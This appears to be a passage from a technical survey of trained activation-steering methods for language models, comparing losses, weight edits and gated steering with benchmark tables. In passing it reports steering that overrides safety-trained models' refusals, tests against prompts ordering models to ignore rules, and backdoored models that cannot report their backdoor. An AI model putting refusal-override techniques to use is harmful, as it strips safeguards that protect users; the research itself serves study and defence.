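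An output loss did not help by itself. In the original benchmark, a vector trained with the language-modelling loss at a fixed strength had the lowest score of twelve methods, well below the difference of means. For RePS, Wu and colleagues drew a random strength at each training step, from 2 to 20 on the Gemma 2 models, and searched more widely over other settings. With these changes, the score for the same loss and layer on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.072 to 0.663.

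Once training works, vectors trained with output losses score more than twice as high as difference-of-means vectors on both Gemma 2 models. The tests of contrastive vectors on changed prompts had left open whether a fixed vector could do better with another objective, and for these concepts it clearly can. However, AxBench reports averages, so it doesn't show how many prompts there are on which steering still moves the model in the wrong direction.

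Although the difference of means steers poorly, it was among the benchmark's best methods for detecting whether a text contains the concept, with an average area under the curve of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A linear probe detected concepts equally well but scored only 0.10 at steering. Later layers may make little use of the direction that best separates two sets of activations.

BiPO's low scores fit the worked example, since most of these concepts are unusual given the instruction. BiPO did well on refusal and personas, where both responses are plausible answers to the question.

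The LoRA edits covered four layers, trained together under the same loss, while the vectors covered only one. With RePS, the four-layer edit scored slightly higher than the single vector on Gemma-2-2B but lower on the three larger models. LoReFT, a version of ReFT applied here at four layers, scored 0.436 on Gemma-3-27B with RePS. Joint training at more layers brought no general benefit in these tests, though Wu and colleagues caution that a longer search over settings might have helped the larger edits.

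Later work has changed how some methods rank. Bao and colleagues cite a score of 0.546 on Gemma-2-9B for sparse autoencoder directions after better feature selection, up from 0.191 in the original benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that such directions can outperform simple baselines. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift adapter steered Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as LoRA across all 500 concepts.

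Small differences on AxBench mean little because choosing the strength on five instructions is noisy. When Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS test on Gemma-2-9B with different random splits, the average ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. Choosing the strength on the test instructions would have given 1.022.

### Learning the strength together with the direction

Bao and colleagues remove this selection step by training $\alpha$ and $v$ together. The difficulty is that the model only sees their product $z = \alpha v$, so one of them can do all the learning while the other barely moves. A training step changes the product by

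$$\Delta z = \Delta\alpha\, v + \alpha\,\Delta v + \Delta\alpha\,\Delta v .$$

Adam, the optimiser they use, rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly its learning rate at every step. The last term is therefore about as large as $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$, the product of the two learning rates. Bao and colleagues require each term to stay at a useful size as the model's width $n$ grows, neither vanishing nor exploding. This gives

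$$\eta_\alpha\,\eta_v = \Theta(1),$$

which means that the product stays within fixed bounds as $n$ grows. If one learning rate scales up with width, the other must scale down by the same factor. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $v$ must also grow no faster than their learning rates.

In practice, they scale the direction's learning rate $\eta_v$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the strength's learning rate $\eta_\alpha$ as $\sqrt{n}$, and they initialize the direction's entries and the strength on those same scales. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so $\sqrt{n} = 48$. With a starting strength of 48 and direction entries of about 1/48, the vector shifts each coordinate by about 1. For a model four times as wide, the strength's learning rate should double and the direction's should halve.

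The rule describes how good settings change with width but does not give their values, so each model and layer still needs a grid search. In the experiment meant to check the theory, concept scores were highest when the strength started large and had a higher learning rate than the direction. But Bao and colleagues kept the direction's learning rate at 0.04 on three models of different widths, so the results support using a higher learning rate for the strength more than they support the predicted scaling with width.

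They estimate that the search requires up to 768 extra training runs but avoids testing 14 strengths for each vector. If a run and a test use the same amount of compute, joint training saves compute overall after about 55 vectors.

### Editing four tokens of the prompt

The other change is where the vector acts. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vector acts on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, rather than on every token of the prompt and response. It affects the response mainly through attention, which carries information from the edited tokens to later ones at every layer above the edit. If the last prompt token is edited, the vector also directly affects the first generated token.

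They compared which prompt tokens to edit, using ten concepts per model. Editing the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but gave poor responses. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 1.58 for the concept and 0.88 overall. Editing only the first two and last two tokens lowered the concept score to 1.33 but raised the overall score to 1.16. Editing eight tokens was slightly worse than editing four.

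The next table gives overall AxBench scores. Among the preference losses, the rows with varied strength use RePS as before, and those with learned strength use only the half of RePS that promotes the concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Language-modelling loss, all tokens, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Language-modelling loss, all tokens, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
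| Language-modelling loss, prompt-only, learned strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference loss, all tokens, varied strength | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss, all tokens, learned strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference loss, prompt-only, learned strength | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Learning the strength helped in five of six comparisons, and applying the vector only to prompt tokens helped in all six. Prompt-only vectors beat learned-strength vectors on all tokens most clearly on Qwen2.5-32B, by about 2.5 standard errors for each loss. Their advantage on the Gemma models is smaller and less certain. The best prompt-only vector clearly beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B but clearly lost to it on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-32B, it led prompting by only about one standard error.

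All-token and prompt-only vectors work differently. Their cosine similarities were below 0.25 even when they were trained for the same concept with the same loss, so a vector that works on all tokens won't simply work on only four. In one case study on Gemma-2-2B, the all-token vector made tokens in the next layer attend heavily to the first token of the text and less to the instruction's content. The prompt-only vector left the attention pattern closer to normal.

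### Arithmetic, long prompts and contrary instructions

The training instructions average about 17 tokens, so a vector that edits only four tokens could lose its effect in a longer prompt. Bao and colleagues tested this by putting five worked examples, totalling about 1,000 tokens, before arithmetic problems. They also rewrote ordinary instructions to forbid the target concept. Each cell gives the result for Gemma-2-2B first and Qwen2.5-32B second, using vectors trained with the language-modelling loss.

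| Method | Arithmetic accuracy (%) | Steering score, long prompts | Steering score, concept forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 / 97.0 | – | – |
| Prompting | 61.0 / 93.4 | 1.03 / 1.47 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Vector on all tokens | 10.7 / 6.6 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.5 / 78.2 | 0.36 / 1.04 | 0.43 / 0.71 |

The all-token vector damaged arithmetic ability in Gemma-2-2B and damaged it even more in Qwen2.5-32B. The prompt-only vector preserved most of that ability in both models. Accuracy slightly understates the models' ability because a response with correct program code but no final number counted as wrong. Such responses can occur when the target concept concerns code.

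On long prompts, the prompt-only vector largely stopped working in Gemma-2-2B, where its concept score was 0.33, compared with 1.18 for the all-token vector. Gemma-2-9B behaved similarly. In Qwen2.5-32B, the two vectors' concept scores were almost equal, and the prompt-only vector did better overall because its responses followed the instruction. Its overall score of 1.04 is close to its 1.05 on short instructions, although the two tests use different sets of concepts. Whether prompt-only steering still works on long prompts therefore seems to depend on the model, but one large model is weak evidence that size is the reason.

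Vectors were much harder to override than prompts. This is useful if an operator wants a rule to hold against users who try to break it, and harmful if the vector overrides a reasonable request. Halving the strength of the all-token vector on Qwen2.5-32B brought arithmetic accuracy back up to 82%, but the steering score with the concept forbidden fell to 0.15, about the same as prompting.

### Concept DAS and the case against strong output losses

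*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that these losses are too demanding for steering. They come from fine-tuning, where the aim is to impose a preference on a model. Applied to a small edit, they can cause overfitting and unnatural text. The paper hypothesizes that steering works best when it finds the mechanism the model already uses for a concept.

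Its method, Concept DAS, builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced for locating variables inside a network. DAS runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. It rotates both activations with a learned matrix $R$, replaces some coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the two activations, and $P$ keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero, the result is

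$$R^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,R h_b + P\,R h_s\big].$$

With a single swapped coordinate, this reduces to

$$h_b + \big(u^{\top} h_s - u^{\top} h_b\big)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the learned direction. For $u = (1, 0)$, a base of $(3, 4)$ and a source of $(7, 1)$ give $(7, 4)$. If $u$ really carries a concept, the model should now behave as though the base input had the source's value of that concept.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models keep track of a person's pronouns. It measures success by how often the output after a swap matches the prediction. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), ordinary DAS trains the rotation with the model's weights frozen, and its loss rewards the one output the swap should produce.

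Concept DAS keeps the swap but changes the loss. It trains the output distribution after the swap to be close to a counterfactual distribution, which is roughly what the model would output if the concept were present or absent. Suppose the model would give "bridge" a probability of 0.3 as the next word when the concept is present. If the next word in the example response is "bridge", a language-modelling loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, whereas Concept DAS's loss is lowest at 0.3.

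The two losses would have the same minimum if training used unlimited examples drawn from the counterfactual distribution, because "bridge" would appear in only 30% of them. The choice between the losses matters when training repeats 72 examples several times, or when another model wrote the examples.

The swap also removes the need to choose a strength, since the source activation supplies the value. Exchanging the roles of base and source turns adding a concept into removing it. But even though each coordinate's value comes from a real activation, a swap can create a combination of coordinates that no real input produces.

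On AxBench, Concept DAS did not always beat preference losses, though it may benefit more from larger models. In two safety case studies, it overrode the refusals of safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor in a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer). In both, it steered systematically and preserved general abilities. The paper presents the method as a complement to preference losses.

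Experiments by Bao and colleagues offer some support for the overfitting argument. On Gemma-2-2B, a rank-1 version of ReFT, which is slightly more flexible than a vector, steered well on its 72 training instructions but failed on new ones. Bao and colleagues suspect that the same problem explains why rank-4 LoReFT scored below their vectors. When vectors were applied to all tokens, the preference loss did more damage than the language-modelling loss. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on a short version of MMLU fell from 74% without steering to 54% with the language-modelling loss and 41% with the preference loss.

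Much of the drop in arithmetic accuracy seems to come from editing every generated token rather than from maximising the probability of example text. Editing only four prompt tokens instead of all tokens restored much of the accuracy with the language-modelling loss unchanged, and the choice between the two losses then made no significant difference.

### Imitating a prompt

Another way to take the target from the model itself is to copy what a successful prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, let a model write responses under a steering prompt and compared its activations on those responses with and without the prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts every token equally. Their edit therefore computes a strength for each token from its activation:

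$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w^{\top}h + b)\,v .$$

They trained it with two losses. The first is the language-modelling loss on the prompted responses. The second is the squared difference between steered and prompted activations, summed over the edited layer and every later one. Like the first, the second loss sends gradients back through the later layers, so training can account for those layers without a loss on the output.

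Heyman and Vandeputte fitted one version that edits a single layer and another that edits all layers jointly. They expected edits at every layer to add noise that spreads through the model, but found that a suitable joint objective could limit this risk. The output loss worked better for some attributes that a single direction describes poorly, even when its strength varies by token. Their best versions outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when the comparison required coherent text, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

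### How far the tests reach beyond the training data

All these methods have passed some test on new prompts, but the tests differ.

| Method | New instructions | Longer or hostile prompts | Other tasks or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | New questions about the same behaviour | Questions with adversarial strings | MMLU; two models fine-tuned from Llama 2 |
| RePS | AlpacaEval | Orders to ignore a rule; many examples of breaking it | – |
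| Prompt-only vectors | AlpacaEval | 1,000-token prompts; instructions that forbid the concept | Short versions of MMLU and GSM8K |
| Concept DAS | AxBench | – | Refusal and backdoor case studies |

BiPO has the widest test across languages. Its persona vectors, trained on English responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, also steered a version of the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions when the questions were in Chinese. The two models share most of their weights, so this result is stronger evidence that the vectors transfer between languages than that they transfer between models.

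Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two output losses under attack, RePS and the language-modelling loss. They used vectors to enforce 20 rules while users' messages told the model to ignore the rules. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS scored 0.870 for keeping to the rules, the language-modelling loss 0.728, and a system prompt 0.427. The two losses differed by only 0.011 when the task was to express a concept. But RePS, unlike the language-modelling loss, trains for suppression, and it also led by 0.12 on suppression without an attack. Its advantage under attack may therefore reflect better suppression in general rather than better transfer to hostile prompts.

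Neither the attacks on RePS nor the long-prompt tests included a difference-of-means vector. Output losses beat difference of means on AxBench, but those tests used short, ordinary instructions, so it is unknown whether the lead of output losses grows or shrinks on prompts less like the training data.

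## Vectors trained by reinforcement learning, and comparison with weight changes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses, unlike the output losses in the previous section. It only needs a way to score what the steered model writes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Researchers often train weights in the same way, so they can compare activation edits with weight changes under the same objective.

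### Training on a checked answer

The method adds a vector $s_\ell$, initially zero, to the residual stream at the end of layer $\ell$. One training step works as follows:

1. The steered model writes 16 answers to each of 128 problems.
2. A checking program gives each answer $y$ to a problem $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$.
3. The average reward for that problem is subtracted, which leaves the advantage $a(x,y)$.
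4. The vectors move a little way along the average of $a(x,y)\,\nabla_s \log p_s(y \mid x)$, where $p_s$ is the steered model's probability.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.25$. A problem that the model always solves or never solves contributes nothing, because every answer has an advantage of 0.

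The study trained on the DeepScaleR problem collection and tested on six other mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Sampled" means the model draws each token at random from its probabilities, as in training, and "greedy" means it always takes the most likely token.

| Model and decoding | Untrained | All weights trained | Vectors at all layers | Best single-layer vector |
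|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | 14.3 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 24.8 | 46.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled | 11.7 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

With sampling, vectors at all layers recovered about 97% of the gain from full training on both models, and the best single vector recovered almost 90%. These shares are inflated because the untrained Qwen model gains 10.5 points from greedy decoding alone. Measured from that higher baseline, the all-layer vectors recovered 84%.

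Training vectors at all 28 layers together helped by one to three points with sampling. With greedy decoding, the best single-layer vector did slightly better than all 28 together, although choosing the best of 28 by test score biases the comparison in its favour. The paper suggests that a single vector engages the right mechanism but can't make the model's choices certain enough.

### What later layers receive

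To track a vector's effect through the model, the team added the vector trained for layer $i$ and recorded how the residual stream changed at a later layer $\ell$. They computed two cosine similarities. The first is between the change at each token and the average change over the dataset, and it is high when the vector shifts every token in the same direction. The second is between the change and $s_\ell$, the vector trained for layer $\ell$.

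In Qwen, the shift was nearly uniform at the next layer, with a similarity of at least 0.8. In later layers, the similarity fell to about 0.3 for vectors added early, then rose again near the output. Llama's shifts varied more, with similarities as low as 0.74 at the next layer and 0.24 in later layers. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the effect of a constant edit gradually comes to depend on the prompt.

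The other similarity was low. The shift produced by adding a vector at layer 10 of Qwen had a similarity of 0.51 to the vector trained for layer 11, 0.18 to the one for layer 16 and 0.09 to the one for layer 19. Random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02, so some overlap remains.

Many layers therefore give similar accuracy, but their vectors are not interchangeable, unlike those of contrastive activation addition. They also reinforce each other less when added. The sum of 28 shifts of equal length would be 28 times as long as one shift if they all pointed the same way, but only $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$ times as long if they were all at right angles to each other.

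Separately trained vectors might still overshoot at the output if they were all used at once. In Qwen, the average shifts from all the earlier injection points had pairwise similarities of at least 0.75 by the end of the last layer. The study reports results only for vectors trained together or used alone, so it doesn't test this.

The team concludes that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. To support this, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones, and neither worked as well. The similar shifts at the output suggest that these mechanisms have much the same effect.

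Vectors trained on the output still work poorly at some layers. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 36% and 38%. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse because the normalisation at the start of layer 25 limited their effect. A vector placed just after that normalisation closed most of the gap.

Some of the gain also comes from a superficial change. The vector at Qwen's last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

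### Other datasets, models and prompt templates

An earlier paper from the same group, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), tested transfer between GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It trained four models on either dataset and tested them on both. It used the same reinforcement-learning procedure whether it trained vectors at every layer, LoRA or all the weights. The table averages the results over the four models.

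| Training data → test data | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → MATH | 15.9 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K → MATH | 15.9 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K → GSM8K | 24.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 24.3 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 72.1 |

Training on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered MATH scores by 1.9 points for the vectors and 6.1 for full training. Training on MATH instead of GSM8K lowered GSM8K scores by 9.0 points for the vectors and 10.2 for full training. The vectors thus transferred at least as well as full training, and Sinii and colleagues attribute the cases where vectors did better to the regularising effect of having so few parameters. However, both datasets contain mathematics problems with the same answer format, so the shift is mild. Two of the untrained models scored about 1% on both datasets, probably in part because they rarely put the answer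 in the required box.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also moved all-layer vectors between related models, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Across 14 transfers, the moved vectors gave on average 37% of the gain from a model's own vectors. The best transfer gave 94%, while the worst slightly lowered accuracy.

Transfer between models could depend on the prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each problem. When both models used the same template, vectors from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. When the instruction-tuned model used a different template, the same vectors left its accuracy at 11.7%, compared with 11.8% without steering. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned model itself reached 26.1% with that template, so there was room to improve. An output-based objective did not make these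 vectors robust to a change of template, at least when the model also changed.

### When an activation edit can imitate a weight change

Changing the weights of a linear layer from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ changes its output to

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h,$$

which is the same as adding $\Delta W h$ to the output. A constant vector can imitate this only if $\Delta W h$ is about the same for every input. The smallest LoRA update has the form $\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}$ and adds the direction $b$ with weight $a^{\top}h$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) therefore describes it as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. With $b = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0, 0.5)$, it adds $(2, 0)$ to the output when $h = (3, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$ when $h = (3, 8)$.

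Steering can also be rewritten as a weight change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) formulates activation steering as a change to only a layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output. An affine map on the output can also be folded into the weights, since $\omega \odot (Wh) + b$ is still a linear layer with a bias.

An MLP is harder to match because it has a nonlinear function $\phi$ between two matrices, $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares small changes to its input with small changes to its weights:

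$$\Delta y_{\text{input}} \approx W_2 D W_1\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta y_{\text{weights}} \approx W_2 D\,\Delta W_1\,h + \Delta W_2\,\phi(W_1 h),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of $\phi$. Editing the input reproduces the first weight term if some $\Delta h$ satisfies $W_1\Delta h = \Delta W_1 h$. It has no counterpart for the last term, which a change to the output matrix adds directly. An edit after the MLP can supply that term.

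The paper recommends editing the residual stream at every layer, after the MLP's output has been added to it. An edit to the MLP's output alone can depend only on that output, which made up 40% to 70% of the size of the whole stream in a Llama model, while an edit to the stream can also depend on what attention and earlier layers have added.

Even there, the two kinds of change are not equivalent. Suppose a layer computes $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 1 and $-1$ give outputs of 2 and $-1$. Changing the weights to rescale $F$ can turn these outputs into 1 and $-1$, but rescaling the sum cannot. Halving the sum gives 1 and $-0.5$, which no rescaling of $F$ can produce because $F(-1)$ is zero.

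### How errors grow

An activation edit that only approximately imitates a weight change leaves an error, and later layers process that error too. If two activations differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then after normalisation they differ by at most $\varepsilon/s$, where $s$ is the smaller of the standard deviations of their coordinates. For a gated MLP with a sigmoid gate, including the residual connection, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a bound on the new error. When the remaining weights are the same in both models, it is

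$$\varepsilon\left[1 + \frac{\lVert W_d\rVert\,\lVert W_u\rVert}{s}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{4}\lVert W_g\rVert + 1\right)\right].$$

Here $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are the MLP's gate, input and output matrices, $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, and $n$ is the width of the residual stream. A difference in the weights adds further error at each layer. Attention adds its own terms, because a shift changes both the information each token passes on and how much attention it receives.

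If $n = 4096$ and $s$ and every norm equal 1, the bracket is 18, so the bound allows an error to grow 324-fold over two MLPs. This is a worst case and a poor guide to typical growth. The bound is tighter in later layers, where the residual stream vectors are longer and $s$ is therefore larger.

### Accuracy against fine-tuning

The recommended edit is a small trained network, $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, rather than a steering vector. Its inner layer has eight units, and in the main tests $\phi$ is the identity, so the edit is linear in $h$. The team trained it with an ordinary supervised loss on six tasks: three on commonsense reasoning or reading, two on mathematics and one on evaluating nested lists. They also trained constant vectors at the same sites. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the four models.

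| Model | Rank-8 edit | Constant vectors | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.7 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

The rank-8 edit nearly matched full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. It did better than LoRA on the two small models but worse on Qwen3-4B. Its lead over ReFT may be partly due to which tokens the methods edit, since ReFT edited at most the first and last seven tokens of the prompt.

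Replacing constant vectors with the rank-8 edit, while keeping the same loss and sites, raised scores by 2.4 to 4 points. The difference was largest for Qwen on nested lists, where the constant vectors scored 65%, the rank-8 edit 74% and full fine-tuning 77%. Evaluating a nested list requires different operations on different inputs, which a constant shift can only influence indirectly.

In each of the six tasks, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The paper lists distribution shift as something it did not study, so the results do not establish that the vectors would nearly match fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts, as they did on these tasks.

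### Weight arithmetic

Researchers can also compute a weight change by subtraction, much as contrastive activation addition computes a vector. *Editing models with task arithmetic* defines a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Adding it to a model's weights strengthens the learned behaviour, and subtracting it weakens it. For a given input, a small step along a task vector shifts the activations in a fixed direction, to first order. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this to turn weight updates into steering vectors.

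Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use two fine-tuned models, one trained to show a behaviour and one trained to show its opposite. With weights $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$, the edited model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The subtraction cancels much of what both models learned, such as the format of the training data. Fierro and Roger applied the method to sycophancy and to harmful behaviour, and found that it often generalised further outside the training distribution than activation steering before it damaged general abilities.

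Such an edit can still affect unrelated prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used the subtraction method as a baseline for an edit restricted to the part of the network involved in refusal. Both were meant to make models refuse particular categories of harmful request. At strengths where both methods led to equally frequent refusals of harmful requests, the subtraction method almost always made models refuse more harmless requests.

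Editing the weights does not guarantee lasting behaviour either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote steering directions into the weights and then fine-tuned the models. The behaviour sometimes reverted substantially, even though fine-tuning never undid more than 2% of the weight edit.

### The objective or the form of the edit

A weight edit from two fine-tuned models differs from a difference-of-means vector in two ways. It changes weights instead of activations, and it comes from training that minimises a loss on the output. Comparing those two methods can't show which difference matters. A fair comparison between changing weights and changing activations needs an activation vector that was also trained on the output.

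*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison with Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option in many scenarios that never labelled it as risky. The researchers then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another task, the model learned the distances between a code-named city and other cities, and they asked it which city the code name referred to.

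Outside the training distribution, trained vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one about backdoors, where both failed. LoRA had often learned something close to a vector. The shifts it added at different tokens lay almost along a single line, even when the tokens came from texts as different as a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The comparison slightly favours vectors on the tasks with code names, because Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name's tokens, whereas LoRA had to learn where to act.

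Training more layers together made generalisation worse in two of these tasks. LoRA at every layer almost completely failed the tests on code-named cities and functions. LoRA at one well-chosen layer did much better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. All of these versions minimised a loss on the model's output, so minimising that loss was not enough to ensure generalisation.

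A constant vector can also have an effect that depends on the prompt. In the backdoor task, the model had to act riskily only when a trigger was present. A vector added at the last token achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, apparently because it changed how that token attends to the trigger. The model still could not report that it had a backdoor.

Training the same form of edit with different objectives shows what the objective contributes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) trained a tiny weight edit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of example solutions. Before this training, the model scored 76%.

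| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much information the edit must store under each objective. Marking four answers right or wrong gives at most four bits per problem, and everything else about the answers is noise that averages out. An example solution contains many details of wording unrelated to correctness, and imitation trains the edit to reproduce them all. The gap shrinks when the edit is large, and imitation worked best with edits of at least a million parameters. The example solutions came from outside the model, so imitating the model's own correct answers might also narrow the gap.

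So when a model can almost produce a behaviour already, the training objective seems to matter more than whether the edit changes the weights or the activations. That choice matters more for tasks like nested lists, where the right change depends on the input. This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and narrow fine-tuning tasks. Sycophancy and similar behaviours still need a test in which a difference-of-means vector, a trained vector and a weight edit are fitted on the same examples and compared on the same unfamiliar prompts, at equal damage to general abilities.

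## Dynamically scaled steering, trained to leave unrelated prompts alone

Most prompts given to a model steered away from toxic text will still be about things like recipes, code and taxes, but most of the losses described so far don't include such prompts. To try to limit side effects, some methods add ordinary text to the loss or check each prompt before steering, while others change the model or the vector itself.

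### What a source-and-target loss leaves open

Suppose one coordinate is 0 on toxic texts, 2 on harmless ones, and 5 on a question about tax law. Adding 2 to every value and adding 2 only to values below 1 both match the target exactly. The two maps therefore have the same loss, but the first moves the tax question to 7 and the second leaves it at 5.

More texts of the same kind wouldn't determine how the map affects unrelated prompts. LinEAS, for example, compares steered toxic texts with unsteered harmless ones, so fitting never applies the map to harmless text. Its effect on other prompts then depends on its form. A constant vector moves them all by the same amount, while an affine map moves them by an amount that depends on its slope. The transport support in AcT leaves extreme values unchanged, but AcT sets the support's limits without any examples of unrelated text.

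### A gate for each layer and token

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando, Suau and colleagues use a control set to learn when to steer. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering map $T$. At each steered layer it computes a gate $h(t)$ from the activation $t$ of the current token and uses it as the steering strength:

$$t \leftarrow \big(1 - h(t)\big)\,t + h(t)\,T(t), \qquad h(t) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} t + b),$$

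where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is the same blend that AcT uses, except that each token gets its own strength between 0 and 1.

The basic version fits a separate gate at each layer:

1. Run the source and control texts through the unsteered model, and average each text's activations over its tokens.
2. Reduce these averages to the five directions along which they vary most.
3. Train a logistic classifier to give source texts the label 1 and control texts the label 0.
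4. During generation, apply the classifier to every token and use its probability as the gate.

The averaging in step 1 is a compromise, because the labels cover whole sentences and don't mark which words make a sentence toxic. Step 2 guards against overfitting to only 64 texts.

The target set affects the map but not the gate. When the target is broad, such as non-toxic text in general, the same kind of text can serve as the control. A narrow target needs separate controls. For example, using a target set of only refusals as the control set would train the gate to stay closed on refusals, but would do little to keep it closed on ordinary requests.

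Gated steering usually works best at an overall strength above 1. The maps come from averages over whole texts, but the gates select the most toxic-looking tokens, which lie further from harmless ones. On Gemma2-2B, the distance between the toxic-looking and harmless tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the average source and target texts.

### Training gates and maps under one loss

The end-to-end version trains the gates together with LinEAS maps. Its loss is

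$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell + \gamma \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \hat c_{\ell,i} - c_{\ell,i} \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum is the LinEAS loss. In the second, $c_{\ell,i}$ is the average activation of control text $i$ at layer $\ell$ in the unsteered model, and $\hat c_{\ell,i}$ is the same average with all the edits in place. The second sum needs no sorting because each control text is compared with itself without steering. Ferrando and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ in their main experiments.

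Without the second sum, the gates open for everything. Take a toxic text at 0, a target of 2 and a map that adds 2. With a gate of $g$ the text moves to $2g$, and the loss is

$$(2g - 2)^2 = 4(1-g)^2 ,$$

which falls until $g$ reaches 1. The simplest way to raise $g$ is to raise the bias $b$, and that opens the gate for all other inputs too. Nothing in the loss pushes back.

The same map moves a control text at 5 by $2g$. If training now includes this text and the gate has the same value for both texts, the total loss is $4(1-g)^2 + 4g^2$. Its minimum is 2, at $g = 0.5$. A gate that is open at 0 and closed at 5 brings the loss to zero, so training now favors a gate that treats the two texts differently.

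The penalty also covers changes at later layers. If an edit at an early layer barely changes a control text's activations at that layer but changes them much more ten layers later, backpropagation can close the early gate. Fitting a classifier at one layer does not account for these later effects.

### Toxicity with and without gates

For the toxicity experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, edited the attention outputs, and tested on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. For each method, they report the strength that gave the least toxic output while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic output.

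| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with gates | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
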